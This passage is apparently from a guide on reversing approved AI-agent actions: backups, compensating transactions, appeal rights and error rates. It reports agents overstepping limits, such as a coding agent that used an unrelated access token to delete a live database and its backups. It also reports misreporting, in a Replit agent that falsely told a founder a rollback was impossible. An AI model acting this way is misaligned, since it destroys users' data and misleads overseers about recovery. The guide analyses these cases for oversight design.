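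The timing is less clear if the reviewer withdraws approval at three seconds past ten, after the database has deleted 400 records. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* notes that a payment made after a withdrawal isn't necessarily a fault if the bank had already committed to it, so the log should record the times of both the commitment and the withdrawal. If the database deletes in batches and checks the approval before each one, the withdrawal can save the remaining 800 records, but the first 400 have to be restored with an undo.

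The company can find most of these faults beforehand by running the clean-up on a copy of the database. It would approve the deletion in one run, reject it in a second, and approve it and then withdraw the approval in a third. The runs should delete 1,200, zero and zero records, respectively. The company should repeat the test whenever it updates the framework, since a fault like CrewAI's is in code that the company didn't write.

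## Undoing the effects of a reversed decision

In the original customer-records case, nobody noticed the mistake until three months after the deletion. By then it was too late to withdraw the approval, so the company has to find out how much it can still put right.

### What undoing takes

| What undoing takes | Example | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a saved state | Deleted records come back from a backup | Orders that failed in the meantime |
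| A compensating action | A refund offsets a wrong charge | An overdraft fee that the charge caused |
| Partial repair | Staff rebuild a lost document from old drafts | Gaps that nobody can fill |
| Nothing works | A stranger has read a leaked secret | The whole effect |

Changing a leaked password doesn't retrieve anything an intruder has already copied. Other effects can't be undone because the moment has passed, as when a wrong call interrupts a tennis rally.

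The re-editing of a Swedish television season may be an example of partial repair. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how the season's finished edit disappeared in 2026. The backups also failed, so the producers had to recut the season from raw footage. Press sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor".

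*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring the state that existed before an action. Someone must have saved that state in full, whoever undoes the action must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state.

These conditions can lapse over time. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) notes that users of the ClickHouse database have 480 seconds by default to restore a dropped table. The hosting company Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups* page. On that schedule, the customer who called after three months would have just missed the last monthly backup.

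Undoing a change can also erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file, followed by someone else's edit to a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A *three-way merge*, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Resetting the company's whole database to September would likewise erase three months of everyone's orders.

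### Snapshots and staging

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents, lists data loss as the most common harm outside tests, in 32 of 72 incidents. Much of this loss is permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 40% of the reports with a known outcome described damage that nobody could fully repair, and 31% described damage that was easy to repair.

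The standard protection is a *snapshot*, a copy of the data at one moment. Kaya and colleagues used a script to make typical mistakes on four common databases. On PostgreSQL, 17 of 21 mistakes permanently destroyed protected records when there was no backup. None did with the minimum backup described in the vendor's documentation. The test favored backups, though, because nobody did any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake.

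In a second experiment, small AI models worked on tasks with hidden dangers and no specially prepared backups. The share of trials with permanent loss ranged from zero on Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table, to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. But in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the only protected records lost were in a backup copy of the orders. Most of these losses came from one task, where the agent had to remove everything that wasn't on a list. The list omitted the backup, which shows how an agent can delete a backup stored beside the original during a cleanup.

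Software may have to restore the agent's context as well as the data. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes this context, which software can always roll back, from the agent's effects on the world, which it can only sometimes roll back. If an agent deletes records and the company restores them but not the context, the agent continues from a conversation in which they are still deleted. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the data and the context to the same checkpoint and keeps a note of the failed attempt.

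*Staging* holds an agent's changes in a separate area until someone accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a file system that does this and also takes snapshots as the agent works. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the agent mistook the side effects for part of the task, but the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. The final review still depends on a person who may approve changes without looking, and YoloFS covers only files.

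### Compensating actions

A company can't undo a payment that has gone out by restoring a snapshot, because it doesn't control the bank's records. It needs a *compensating transaction*, a new action that offsets the old one. In 1987, database researchers described a way to organise these called a *saga*, which pairs each step of a long job with a step that offsets it. Suppose an agent has reserved stock, charged a card and booked a courier. To undo the job, the software cancels the courier, refunds the card and releases the stock. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

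*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply similar ideas to AI agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating steps when it plans the job and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its actions, and a separate "undo agent" can revert them.

Compensation can also go wrong. If the company issues a refund and the bank's confirmation gets lost, software that tries again may pay the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this fault in tasks such as payments and database changes. The agents completed 83.5% of trials when nothing went wrong. Among the trials they could complete, they recovered from a lost confirmation in only 46.7%. With simple retries, 53% of all trials produced a duplicate effect.

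An *idempotency key*, a unique code that lets the receiving system detect a repeated request, eliminated duplicates at the three services that supported it. The main study used two small models, but commercial models showed a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using the recovery features of agent software on real work. Nineteen described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the rest were unclear. Rollback fully recovered the work in one of 15 reports. One person typed "/undo" to reverse an agent's bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. None of the study's 38 products in practical use could compensate for effects an agent had caused in outside systems.

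The true success rate is probably much higher, because most of the reports come from sites where people post when something breaks. But the reports show that an undo command can work as designed and still lose something the user wanted to keep.

### Delaying an action

A company can also make an action easier to undo by delaying when it becomes final. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, hit a login problem while working on a test system. According to Kaya and colleagues, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same request deleted the backups on that volume and the outage lasted 30 hours.

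Railway hosted the database, and its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to cancel such a deletion. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that Railway's API, the interface that programs use, had no such delay. Railway recovered the data from its own backups. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours.

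The best delay depends on the action. Suppose an approval is harmful with probability p, and the harm would cost L once the action becomes final. While the action waits, someone may notice the mistake, which takes T hours on average. If each hour of waiting costs d, a delay of t hours has an expected cost of

pL·exp(−t/T) + dt

The first part is the expected loss from mistakes that nobody catches in time, and the second is the cost of waiting. The total is lowest when

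t = T·ln(pL / (dT))

With p = 2%, L = €10,000, T = 6 hours and d = €5, the best delay is about 11 hours. It reduces the expected cost from €200 to about €87. A 48-hour delay would cost about €240, more than no delay.

If dT is at least as large as pL, the company shouldn't wait. With the other figures unchanged, this happens once mistakes take an average of 40 hours to surface.

The formula assumes that an unnoticed mistake is equally likely to come to light in every hour of the delay. It also assumes that catching the mistake prevents the whole loss during the delay and none of it afterwards, and that the delay doesn't make reviewers less careful. The first assumption is doubtful because a pending deletion changes nothing that a customer can see. Unless the company tells people about the deletion, they may have no chance of noticing the mistake until the delay is over. In *Don't Let AI Agents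 YOLO Your Files*, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that covered detection, but that harm had already happened.

*Soft deletion* hides records immediately but keeps them for a while. If the deletion was a mistake, orders fail and customers complain while the data can still be restored. These failures do some harm, but a delay in reversing the decision does much less harm than it would if the data were gone.

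For the 1,200 customers, T might be 30 days, since some order only about once a month. If delay cost €5 an hour, none would be worthwhile. If keeping the hidden records costs one cent an hour, the formula gives a delay of about 100 days, which would have covered the customer who called after three months. Here L is only the loss that restoring the records would prevent.

### Which actions need approval first

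Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions agents take, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi instead counted the tools available to agents and labelled 115 of 536 irreversible, which is 21.5% of all the tools and 57% of the 203 that change anything.

The two results are compatible because agents can have many dangerous tools but rarely use them. Both results rely heavily on AI-generated labels, and Anthropic had to judge each action in isolation. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible actions a day.

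Waghmare and Sufi suggest matching the approval rule to how hard the action is to undo. An agent may read freely, and may make a change that it can restore exactly as long as it tells someone afterwards. If undoing the change would take a compensating action, the agent should ask first or stay within a budget that someone has already approved. If recovery would be hard, it should ask every time, and it should never take an irreversible action on its own authority. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades actions similarly, from drafting a memo, which is fully reversible, to moving funds, which is not.

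Reversibility shouldn't be the only test for whether an agent's action goes to a person for review. If an agent suspends a hospital's account for an hour, the suspension is easy to reverse but could do serious harm in the meantime. Fatouros and colleagues send an action to a person if it is irreversible, high-impact or low-confidence.

Sorting actions this way may not save reviewers much work. Waghmare and Sufi's rules called for 1,904 approvals across 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, while asking before every change called for 1,895. Their rules also checked whether an agent might be sending data out, which added prompts but caught more attacks in other recordings. To reduce prompts, a company probably has to make more actions reversible, as YoloFS does, instead of just labelling them.

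Wrongly labeling an action as reversible can defeat the scheme, because an agent takes the action without asking and the undo then fails. Suppose a harmful action costs €100 if someone can undo it and €10,000 if nobody can. A company that thinks the undo works 99% of the time will expect to lose about €200 per harmful action. If the undo works only half the time, the average loss is €5,050, about 25 times as much.

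In the PocketOS case, anyone who had learned from Railway's dashboard that volume deletions were reversible would have been wrong to expect the same of deletions through the API. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar exception in their own labels. They had marked saving a change in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, as fully restorable, but if the user was in the middle of combining two versions, the documented undo lost the markers showing that the combination was in progress.

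Sufi also rechecked 148 of the labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. He moved 67 to a class that was harder to undo and only six to an easier one. This suggests that the original labels were too optimistic, although the check was not independent.

Agents shouldn't label their own actions as reversible or irreversible. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a company's live database and told the company's founder that a rollback was impossible. Kaya and colleagues note that the platform's rollback then restored the data. A company should test each undo on a copy of the real system, including after other people have made changes, and treat any action whose undo it hasn't tested as irreversible.

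### Reversing decisions in bulk

One bad decision is often a sign of others. R-07 may have approved other requests without looking at them, and other reviewers may have applied the same faulty version 3 of the deletion policy. The ICO cites a single rogue reviewer as an example of why organisations need a way to overturn decisions.

If reviewer R-07 was careless, the company searches the decision records for everything R-07 decided since the problem began. If version 3 of a policy was faulty, it searches for every decision made under that version, regardless of who made it. It then has to trace each decision to its effects, which is possible only if the software recorded the connection at the time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

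Before anyone reviews these decisions again, the company should suspend the automatic deletion of relevant backups and hold any pending actions that rely on the same policy. Otherwise some mistakes will become permanent while the decisions await review.

If R-07 made 6,000 decisions and each takes five minutes to review, the full queue will take 500 hours. A reasonable way to rank the decisions is to multiply the chance that each was wrong by the loss that undoing it could still prevent, then divide by its review time.

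| Decision | Chance it was wrong | Loss an undo could still prevent | Review time | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with a surviving backup | 5% | €10,000 | 20 minutes | €25 |
| Suspension still in force | 10% | €2,000 | 10 minutes | €20 |
| Confidential file that a stranger has read | 50% | €0 | 10 minutes | €0 |

The file ranks last because nobody can make the stranger forget its contents. The people named in it may still need a warning, so the company shouldn't use this ranking to decide whom to notify.

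Someone other than R-07 should review the decisions, using the corrected policy. The review should cover rejections as well as approvals, although undoing a wrongful rejection means carrying out the action late, when it may no longer be useful.

When a decision turns out to be wrong, the company should tell the people affected what happened, what it has restored and what they still need to do. It should also tell anyone who acted on the decision, such as a partner that closed a user's account because the company had wrongly suspended them.

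### Models trained on the wrong decisions

The ICO also warns that reviewers' errors can corrupt the AI system. Companies may use review decisions as training data, labelling approved actions as good and rejected ones as bad. Reversing R-07's decisions in the log doesn't change a model already trained on them.

To fix the model, the company needs to know which decisions went into which training set. It can then correct or remove the bad labels, retrain from a version of the model that predates them, and test the result on cases with known answers. Meanwhile, it could use the earlier version if that is safe enough. The company also adds decisions that relied on the faulty model's recommendations to the review queue.

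A few bad labels can do damage if they are concentrated in one area. Suppose R-07, a careless reviewer, supplied only 600 of 100,000 labels, but all 600 were about large deletions, and the whole set had only 800 labels on that subject. An overall accuracy score might hardly change, even though three-quarters of the model's training labels on large deletions came from R-07.

When a reviewer approves almost everything, the labels mostly repeat the old model's recommendations, so training a new model on them passes on the old model's mistakes.

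A reviewer's mistake can also affect an agent without retraining, if software saves the reviewer's correction in the agent's long-term memory. Fatouros and colleagues require a higher level of review before such a correction enters memory. If a saved correction turns out to be wrong, the company has to delete it and trace what the agent did while the correction was in memory.

### Restoring the customers

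Suppose the company copied all 1,200 customer records to a separate encrypted store before the deletion and still has the copy three months later. The company compares the customer numbers with the orders in the other system and finds that 140 of the customers have ordered in the past year. The second reviewer, R-12, reverses the approval for those 140 and lets the other 1,060 deletions stand.

The company can't simply copy the 140 records back. Twelve of the customers have since opened new accounts, so staff merge the old and new records to avoid replacing a current address with an outdated one. Two others have asked the company to erase their data, so their records stay deleted. For the rest, the software restores each customer's record before their regular orders, because the orders refer to that record. Staff then check that a test order goes through.

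Orders had failed for 31 of the customers. The company sends the missing goods to those who still want them and refunds anyone it charged by mistake, using an idempotency key for each refund so that a retry doesn't issue it twice. One café owner has already signed a year's contract with another supplier, so the company can only apologise.

The company also changes the policy so that an order through any system counts as activity. In the next clean-up, it will hide dormant customers' records for 100 days before deleting them.

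## Who can have a decision reopened, and who decides

The company in the running example reopened its deletion decision because one customer happened to call and someone followed up. She had no formal right to a review, and most of the other affected customers didn't know they had the same problem. To find its mistakes more reliably, an organisation needs rules for *appeals*, which are requests by affected people to have a decision looked at again. It also needs a way to start a *second review*, a fresh examination by another person or body, when nobody appeals.

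### How platform users appeal

Social-media platforms offer the best-developed model for reopening decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) gives users in the European Union a sequence of rights when a platform removes a post or suspends an account.

Under Article 17, the platform must send the user a statement of reasons that covers the facts behind the decision, the rule the user supposedly broke, and whether the platform used automation. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, says the platform must also tell the user that they can seek redress from the platform itself, an outside dispute body or a court.

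Under Article 20, if a complaint to the platform shows that a post broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also give reasons for its answer. Under the text reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, qualified staff must supervise these answers. Software may therefore make the first decision by itself, but not the decision on the complaint. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed this way, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

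Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, usually for free. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two other platforms. Its rules are in its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026.

| Question | Complaint to the platform | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | Users the platform restricted, and people whose reports it rejected | The same |
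| How long do they have? | At least six months | Six months for removed posts and suspended accounts |
| On what grounds? | The platform misjudged the content or the user's conduct | The decision didn't fit the platform's own policies, read with human rights in mind |
| Does the decision stand meanwhile? | Usually | Usually |
| Who decides? | The platform, with qualified staff supervising | The Centre's own experts |
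| Do they judge afresh? | Not necessarily, and the same team may answer | Yes, but under the platform's policies |
| Does the result bind? | Yes, the platform must reverse a decision it finds to be wrong | No, but the platform must engage in good faith |

### Adapting the rules to AI oversight

A company that oversees AI agents has to answer the same seven questions, and some of the platforms' answers don't suit it.

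The six-month limit is reasonable for a user who receives a statement of reasons on the day of the decision. The customers whose records the agent deleted received no notice, so their six months should start when the company tells them about the deletion. The company should also keep its backup until the limit expires, because otherwise a customer could win an appeal and be unable to recover the records.

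*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) separates appeals that dispute facts from appeals that dispute norms. In its example, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for their income. The applicant can argue that the bank has the wrong figures, or accept the figures and argue that a fair-lending rule should override the bank's policy.

The distinction matters for the deleted customers because R-07 followed the faulty deletion policy, so a customer who could complain only about misapplied policy would lose. Appeals Centre Europe is similarly limited because it mostly tests decisions against the platform's own rules. A company should also accept complaints about the policy itself and send them to whoever can change it.

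People should also be able to appeal with new information, such as proof of an order in another system. The record should show whether the company reversed the decision because of a mistake, new facts or a changed policy. Otherwise a reviewer who decided sensibly on the information available will appear to have made an error.

Whether a decision should stand during an appeal depends on the harm each way. Let s be the chance that the appeal succeeds, a the daily cost of leaving a wrong decision in force, and b the daily cost of pausing a correct one. Pausing is better when

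s·a > (1 − s)·b

Suppose a trader loses €50 a day while her account is suspended, reopening a bad account costs €10 a day, and 30% of such appeals succeed. The expected loss is €15 a day if the account stays suspended and €7 a day if it is reopened, so the company should restore her account while it decides. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and a suspension that long would cost her €3,250. For someone suspected of planning violence, the potential harm from reopening the account is so large that the ban should stay during the appeal. A partial pause may also be possible, such as letting a suspended user download their files. If an agent is waiting to do something irreversible, an appeal should always hold the action until someone has looked at it.

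The person who decides the appeal shouldn't be the first reviewer or anyone who reports to them. For the customer records, a colleague such as R-12 is probably independent enough. The argument for using an outsider is stronger when a ban costs someone their income, but outsiders have incentives too. Platforms pay for the DSA's dispute bodies and users choose among them, so a body that wants more cases has some reason to rule in users' favor.

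The second reviewer can either judge the case afresh or defer to the first reviewer, overturning the decision only if it was clearly unreasonable. Deference makes sense when the first reviewer knew something that the record can't capture, such as how a caller sounded on the phone. If the record holds everything the first reviewer saw, there is little reason to defer. How much of the first reviewer's reasoning the second should see is a separate question.

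Non-binding rulings depend heavily on the goodwill of the organisation that loses. Eder and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok handled the disputed content as the body recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13%. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta. Two of the article's five writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more. Still, the gap between the two companies is very large. Within a single company, a second reviewer's decision should be binding unless someone with more authority reverses it on the record.

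### Appeals without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions in the year its report covers. In 7,378 of them (72%), it never saw the disputed content because the platform didn't supply it. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the Centre may issue a *default decision* in the user's favour without examining whether the platform was right.

The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the Centre received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. About two-thirds of decisions on removed posts were defaults, compared with about a third for posts that a platform had left up, probably because the Centre can often follow the link and view those posts directly.

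Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, even when the user had given all the agreed identifying details. Sometimes they sent the user's profile description instead, which was of little use. The Centre describes the platforms as "unable or unwilling" to help, but its figures can't distinguish inability from unwillingness. Eder and colleagues offer some support for inability, noting that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision from start to finish, so staff have trouble locating the data and compiling a user's history.

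These users may well have received a statement of reasons, but a second reviewer can't check whether a post broke the hate speech rules by reading a statement that it did. The reviewer needs the post itself, so platforms have to keep it where they can find it for as long as people can appeal.

A default decision in the user's favour should give platforms a reason to keep better records, but in practice the incentive is weak because the decision isn't binding. The Centre says frustrated users write to it every week, which is understandable when they have won and may still be locked out.

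Making defaults binding would create a different problem. The Centre agreed with the platform on about two-thirds of the suspensions it could examine. If the missing cases are similar, a binding default would restore many accounts that deserved suspension, including some scammers' accounts. The missing cases may be different, though, since platforms could be quicker to send evidence when they are confident in a suspension.

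If an organisation is reviewing its own decision and the record is missing, it can treat the case as unreviewed, gather what it can from other systems, and decide again. It should also log the missing record as a separate fault. If nobody can reconstruct the case, the organisation should give the benefit of the doubt to the person who had no control over the records, unless restoring access would endanger someone.

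### The right to contest an automated decision

Data-protection law gives people a separate way to challenge some decisions. Article 22 of the European Union's GDPR restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan, when software makes them alone. An organisation can leave these decisions entirely to software only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. The United Kingdom kept this wording after leaving the EU, and Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from LOTI, a technology body for London's local councils, lists the rights that came with such decisions: to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

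The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, and notes that the change doesn't apply to earlier decisions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

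Article 22C requires an organisation to tell people about significant automated decisions concerning them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the decisions.

Under the ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a human reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, the data the system used, and anything the affected person has added. The organisation should record how the review went, and it must respond within a month, or three if the case is complex. Spot checks don't count as human intervention, because the affected person has to be able to start the review.

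These rights apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they don't cover most AI oversight. If a reviewer properly considers an AI's recommendation, Article 22C doesn't apply to the decision, and the person affected has no right under that article to contest what the reviewer did, though other laws may help.

This could tempt organisations to add a reviewer just to avoid the safeguards. Token approval shouldn't work, because the Act requires meaningful involvement. If a reviewer suspended a trader's account after 40 seconds without opening the evidence, the trader could argue that software had made the decision. An organisation that claims its reviewers are meaningfully involved should expect to have to prove it, and the decision record would be important evidence for both sides.

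### When nobody complains

A user who loses an account usually notices and has a reason to appeal. Wrongful approvals are harder to find through appeals, because the people they harm may not know that an AI acted, that a person approved it, or that anything has happened yet. An organisation that relies on appeals will therefore correct its wrongful rejections much more often than its wrongful approvals.

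The easiest remedy is to tell the people affected, so that they can object. The company could email the 1,200 customers a few weeks before the deletion, with a link that takes them off the deletion list. The café owner who later moved to another supplier would probably have clicked it.

Sometimes an organisation can't tell the person about a decision, because a warning would help a criminal or ruin an investigation. Under a useful rule in the 2025 Act, the police and other law-enforcement bodies may withhold the usual safeguards for automated decisions for reasons like these, but only if they reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. They must do this without waiting for a complaint, because the person can't complain about a decision they don't know about.

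Otherwise someone has to act on behalf of the people affected. Other staff are the obvious candidates because they often see the consequences first. For example, the sales colleague who knew about the other ordering system needs a way to reopen the approval without going through R-07's manager, who may not welcome the news.

Outsiders can also help get a decision reopened, if they can see the problem. The DSA lets people who reported a post appeal when the platform leaves it up, and 39% of the Centre's eligible disputes were of this kind. Many came from civil-society groups. One of them, digiQ in Slovakia, found hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had never assessed. Diakopoulos argues that groups can often contest decisions more effectively than individuals because they have more money, information and staying power. But platforms acted on only a handful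 of the more than 1,000 decisions that the Centre made on disputes from three such groups.

These groups could work from public posts, but they couldn't have seen an agent delete a customer's record or a reviewer dismiss an alert about a private conversation. For AI oversight, the useful outsiders are more likely to be suppliers, business partners and security researchers who encounter the effects of such actions. They need an address to write to and a promise that someone will check the matching decision record.

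A company could also appoint an *internal advocate*, an employee whose job is to argue for people who aren't there. The advocate would read approvals of high-stakes actions and appeal the doubtful ones. For the deletion, an advocate might have asked what would happen to a customer who never logs in. But an advocate judged by the number of successful appeals would pick easy cases, and one who objected to everything would soon lose colleagues' attention. The company would also have to protect the advocate's position, because the job involves regularly telling colleagues they were wrong.

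Finally, the AI system could ask for a second review. An agent that had deleted the records might later see an order fail because the customer's record was missing, and would be well placed to connect the two. A monitoring system could raise a dismissed alert again when new evidence arrived.

A sensible rule would let an agent question an approval at any time but appeal a rejection only once, with new information, while the action stays blocked. Without that limit, an agent could keep appealing until a tired reviewer gave in. A person should make the final decision in either case. Diakopoulos argues that AI systems can't and shouldn't referee disputes over their own decisions, because those disputes involve norms as well as facts.

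### Reversal from above

Managers can overrule a reviewer without waiting for an appeal. If the reviewer wanted to protect someone outside the company, that person may never learn that anyone tried. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that this happened before a mass shooting in Canada.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar had also used a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the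 shooting.

*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. According to Claims Journal (2026), complaints filed in September allege that company leaders vetoed this recommendation.

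Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the plaintiffs in the September complaints blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane. In one complaint, the plaintiffs allege that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified it. They allege this "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it to be true but don't know it first-hand.

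OpenAI denies this account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Lehane had no involvement in the original referral decision, that the investigators don't report to him, and that political and public-relations factors played no part. Altman has apologised to the town because OpenAI didn't alert the police. The company has asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn. No court has ruled on what happened inside the company.

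British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On 3 December, a U.S. federal judge refused to keep the conversations sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, with narrow redactions to remove the parts about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

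The chats can show what a reviewer might have read in June 2025, but not what the reviewers recommended, who answered them or why. Readers will also have to disregard anything written after the ban, since the reviewers couldn't have known about it.

The rule in force at the time also matters. According to *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), OpenAI's standard was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote in the letter that the company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary also wrote that the company would refer the same account today. Global News asked exactly when the criteria changed and reported no answer.

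Loosening a rule like this is a good reason to reopen cases decided under the stricter version. Canada's AI minister said OpenAI would review those cases and report any that met the new standard to the police. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company didn't specifically confirm this. Nobody else could easily start such a review, because people who might be in danger from a flagged user don't know the case exists.

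### What to record when someone overrules a reviewer

The ordinary decision record needs some additions when a manager overrules a reviewer. The examples below are for a decision about whether to alert the police.

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's recommendation, in their own words, with the time | A manager's later summary might make it sound weaker |
| Whether the reviewer could decide or only recommend | This shows whether the manager reversed a decision or made the first one |
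| What each person read | The reviewer may have read every message and the manager only a summary |
| The referral rule and its version | Investigators can judge the decision by the rule that applied |
| Who made the final decision, and whom they consulted | This shows whether people outside the safety team took part |
| The manager's reason, with an answer to the reviewer's main points | "Below threshold" doesn't explain why the reviewer was wrong |
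| The reviewer's response | A reviewer who learns new facts may agree, and one who still objects should be able to say so |
| What would reopen the case, and when someone will check | For example, the same person opens another account |

Managers may be reluctant to write all this down because a plaintiff's lawyer could use it later. Some would settle the matter by phone instead. The software can make that harder by preventing anyone from closing a case with an open recommendation until the entries are complete, and by letting the reviewer add a note that the manager can't edit.

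A record can also protect the company. If Lehane played no part in the decision, an entry from June 2025 naming the people who did would be much stronger evidence than a statement made after the lawsuits began.

A reviewer who still disagrees needs someone to appeal to. For a possible threat to life, that could be a senior person outside the manager's chain of command who must answer within hours. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them. He wants independent authority over the companies.

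The same rules should apply when a manager orders a referral that the reviewer opposed. Sending the police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel can harm that person, who may never learn who made the decision or how to challenge it.

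## Estimating how many decisions are wrong

An organisation that lets people reopen decisions can count how many it reverses. The *overturn rate* is the number of reversals divided by the number of decisions that someone re-examined. It can differ greatly from the *error rate*, the share of all decisions that were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal, and hardly anyone appeals a wrongful approval.

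### What the published rates count

| Decisions | Appeals | Reversed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' moderation decisions in the EU, complaints to the platform | 165 million | About 50 million | 30% |
| Platforms' moderation decisions in the EU, disputes that an outside body could examine | 2,907 | 1,714 | 59% |
| Bans on Claude users, January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

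The 30% comes from the European Commission and covers complaints that the platforms judged themselves. Complaining to a platform takes little effort, so many people probably complain about correct decisions.

Appeals Centre Europe's 59% overturn rate covers only the disputes where it could see the content. Including its default decisions would have raised the rate to 88%. The rate also depends on the mix of disputes. The Centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave a post up, 52% of decisions to remove one and 35% of account suspensions. More than seven in ten of the disputes it examined were about posts that a platform had left up, and many of those came from groups that look for hate speech. If each type had made up a third of the cases, the overall rate would have been 50%.

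Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same six months, so appeals equalled about 3.5% of bans and reversals about 0.4%. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, and wrongly banned users were at least as likely to appeal as other banned users, then between 0.4% and 11% of the bans were wrong, or 42,000 to 1.2 million accounts. This range is rough because some of the appeals may concern bans from before January, and others may still have been waiting for an answer in June.

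A single set of appeals can also produce two approval rates, depending on whether duplicates are counted. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, approved 3,255 user appeals in the first half of 2025, rejected 2,960 and set aside 1,441 as duplicates. It therefore approved 43% of all the appeals, but 52% of the ones it decided. Another 161 appeals came from people unhappy with how Tumblr had handled their reports, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that Tumblr had handled the reports well, because Automattic rejected only two of these appeals on their merits. It classed the other 159 as invalid, typically because they contained a new report or a new appeal.

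### How appeals select mistakes

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 customer refunds and reviewers approve 9,000 of them. An all-knowing observer would count the following.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 8,820 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Rejections | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

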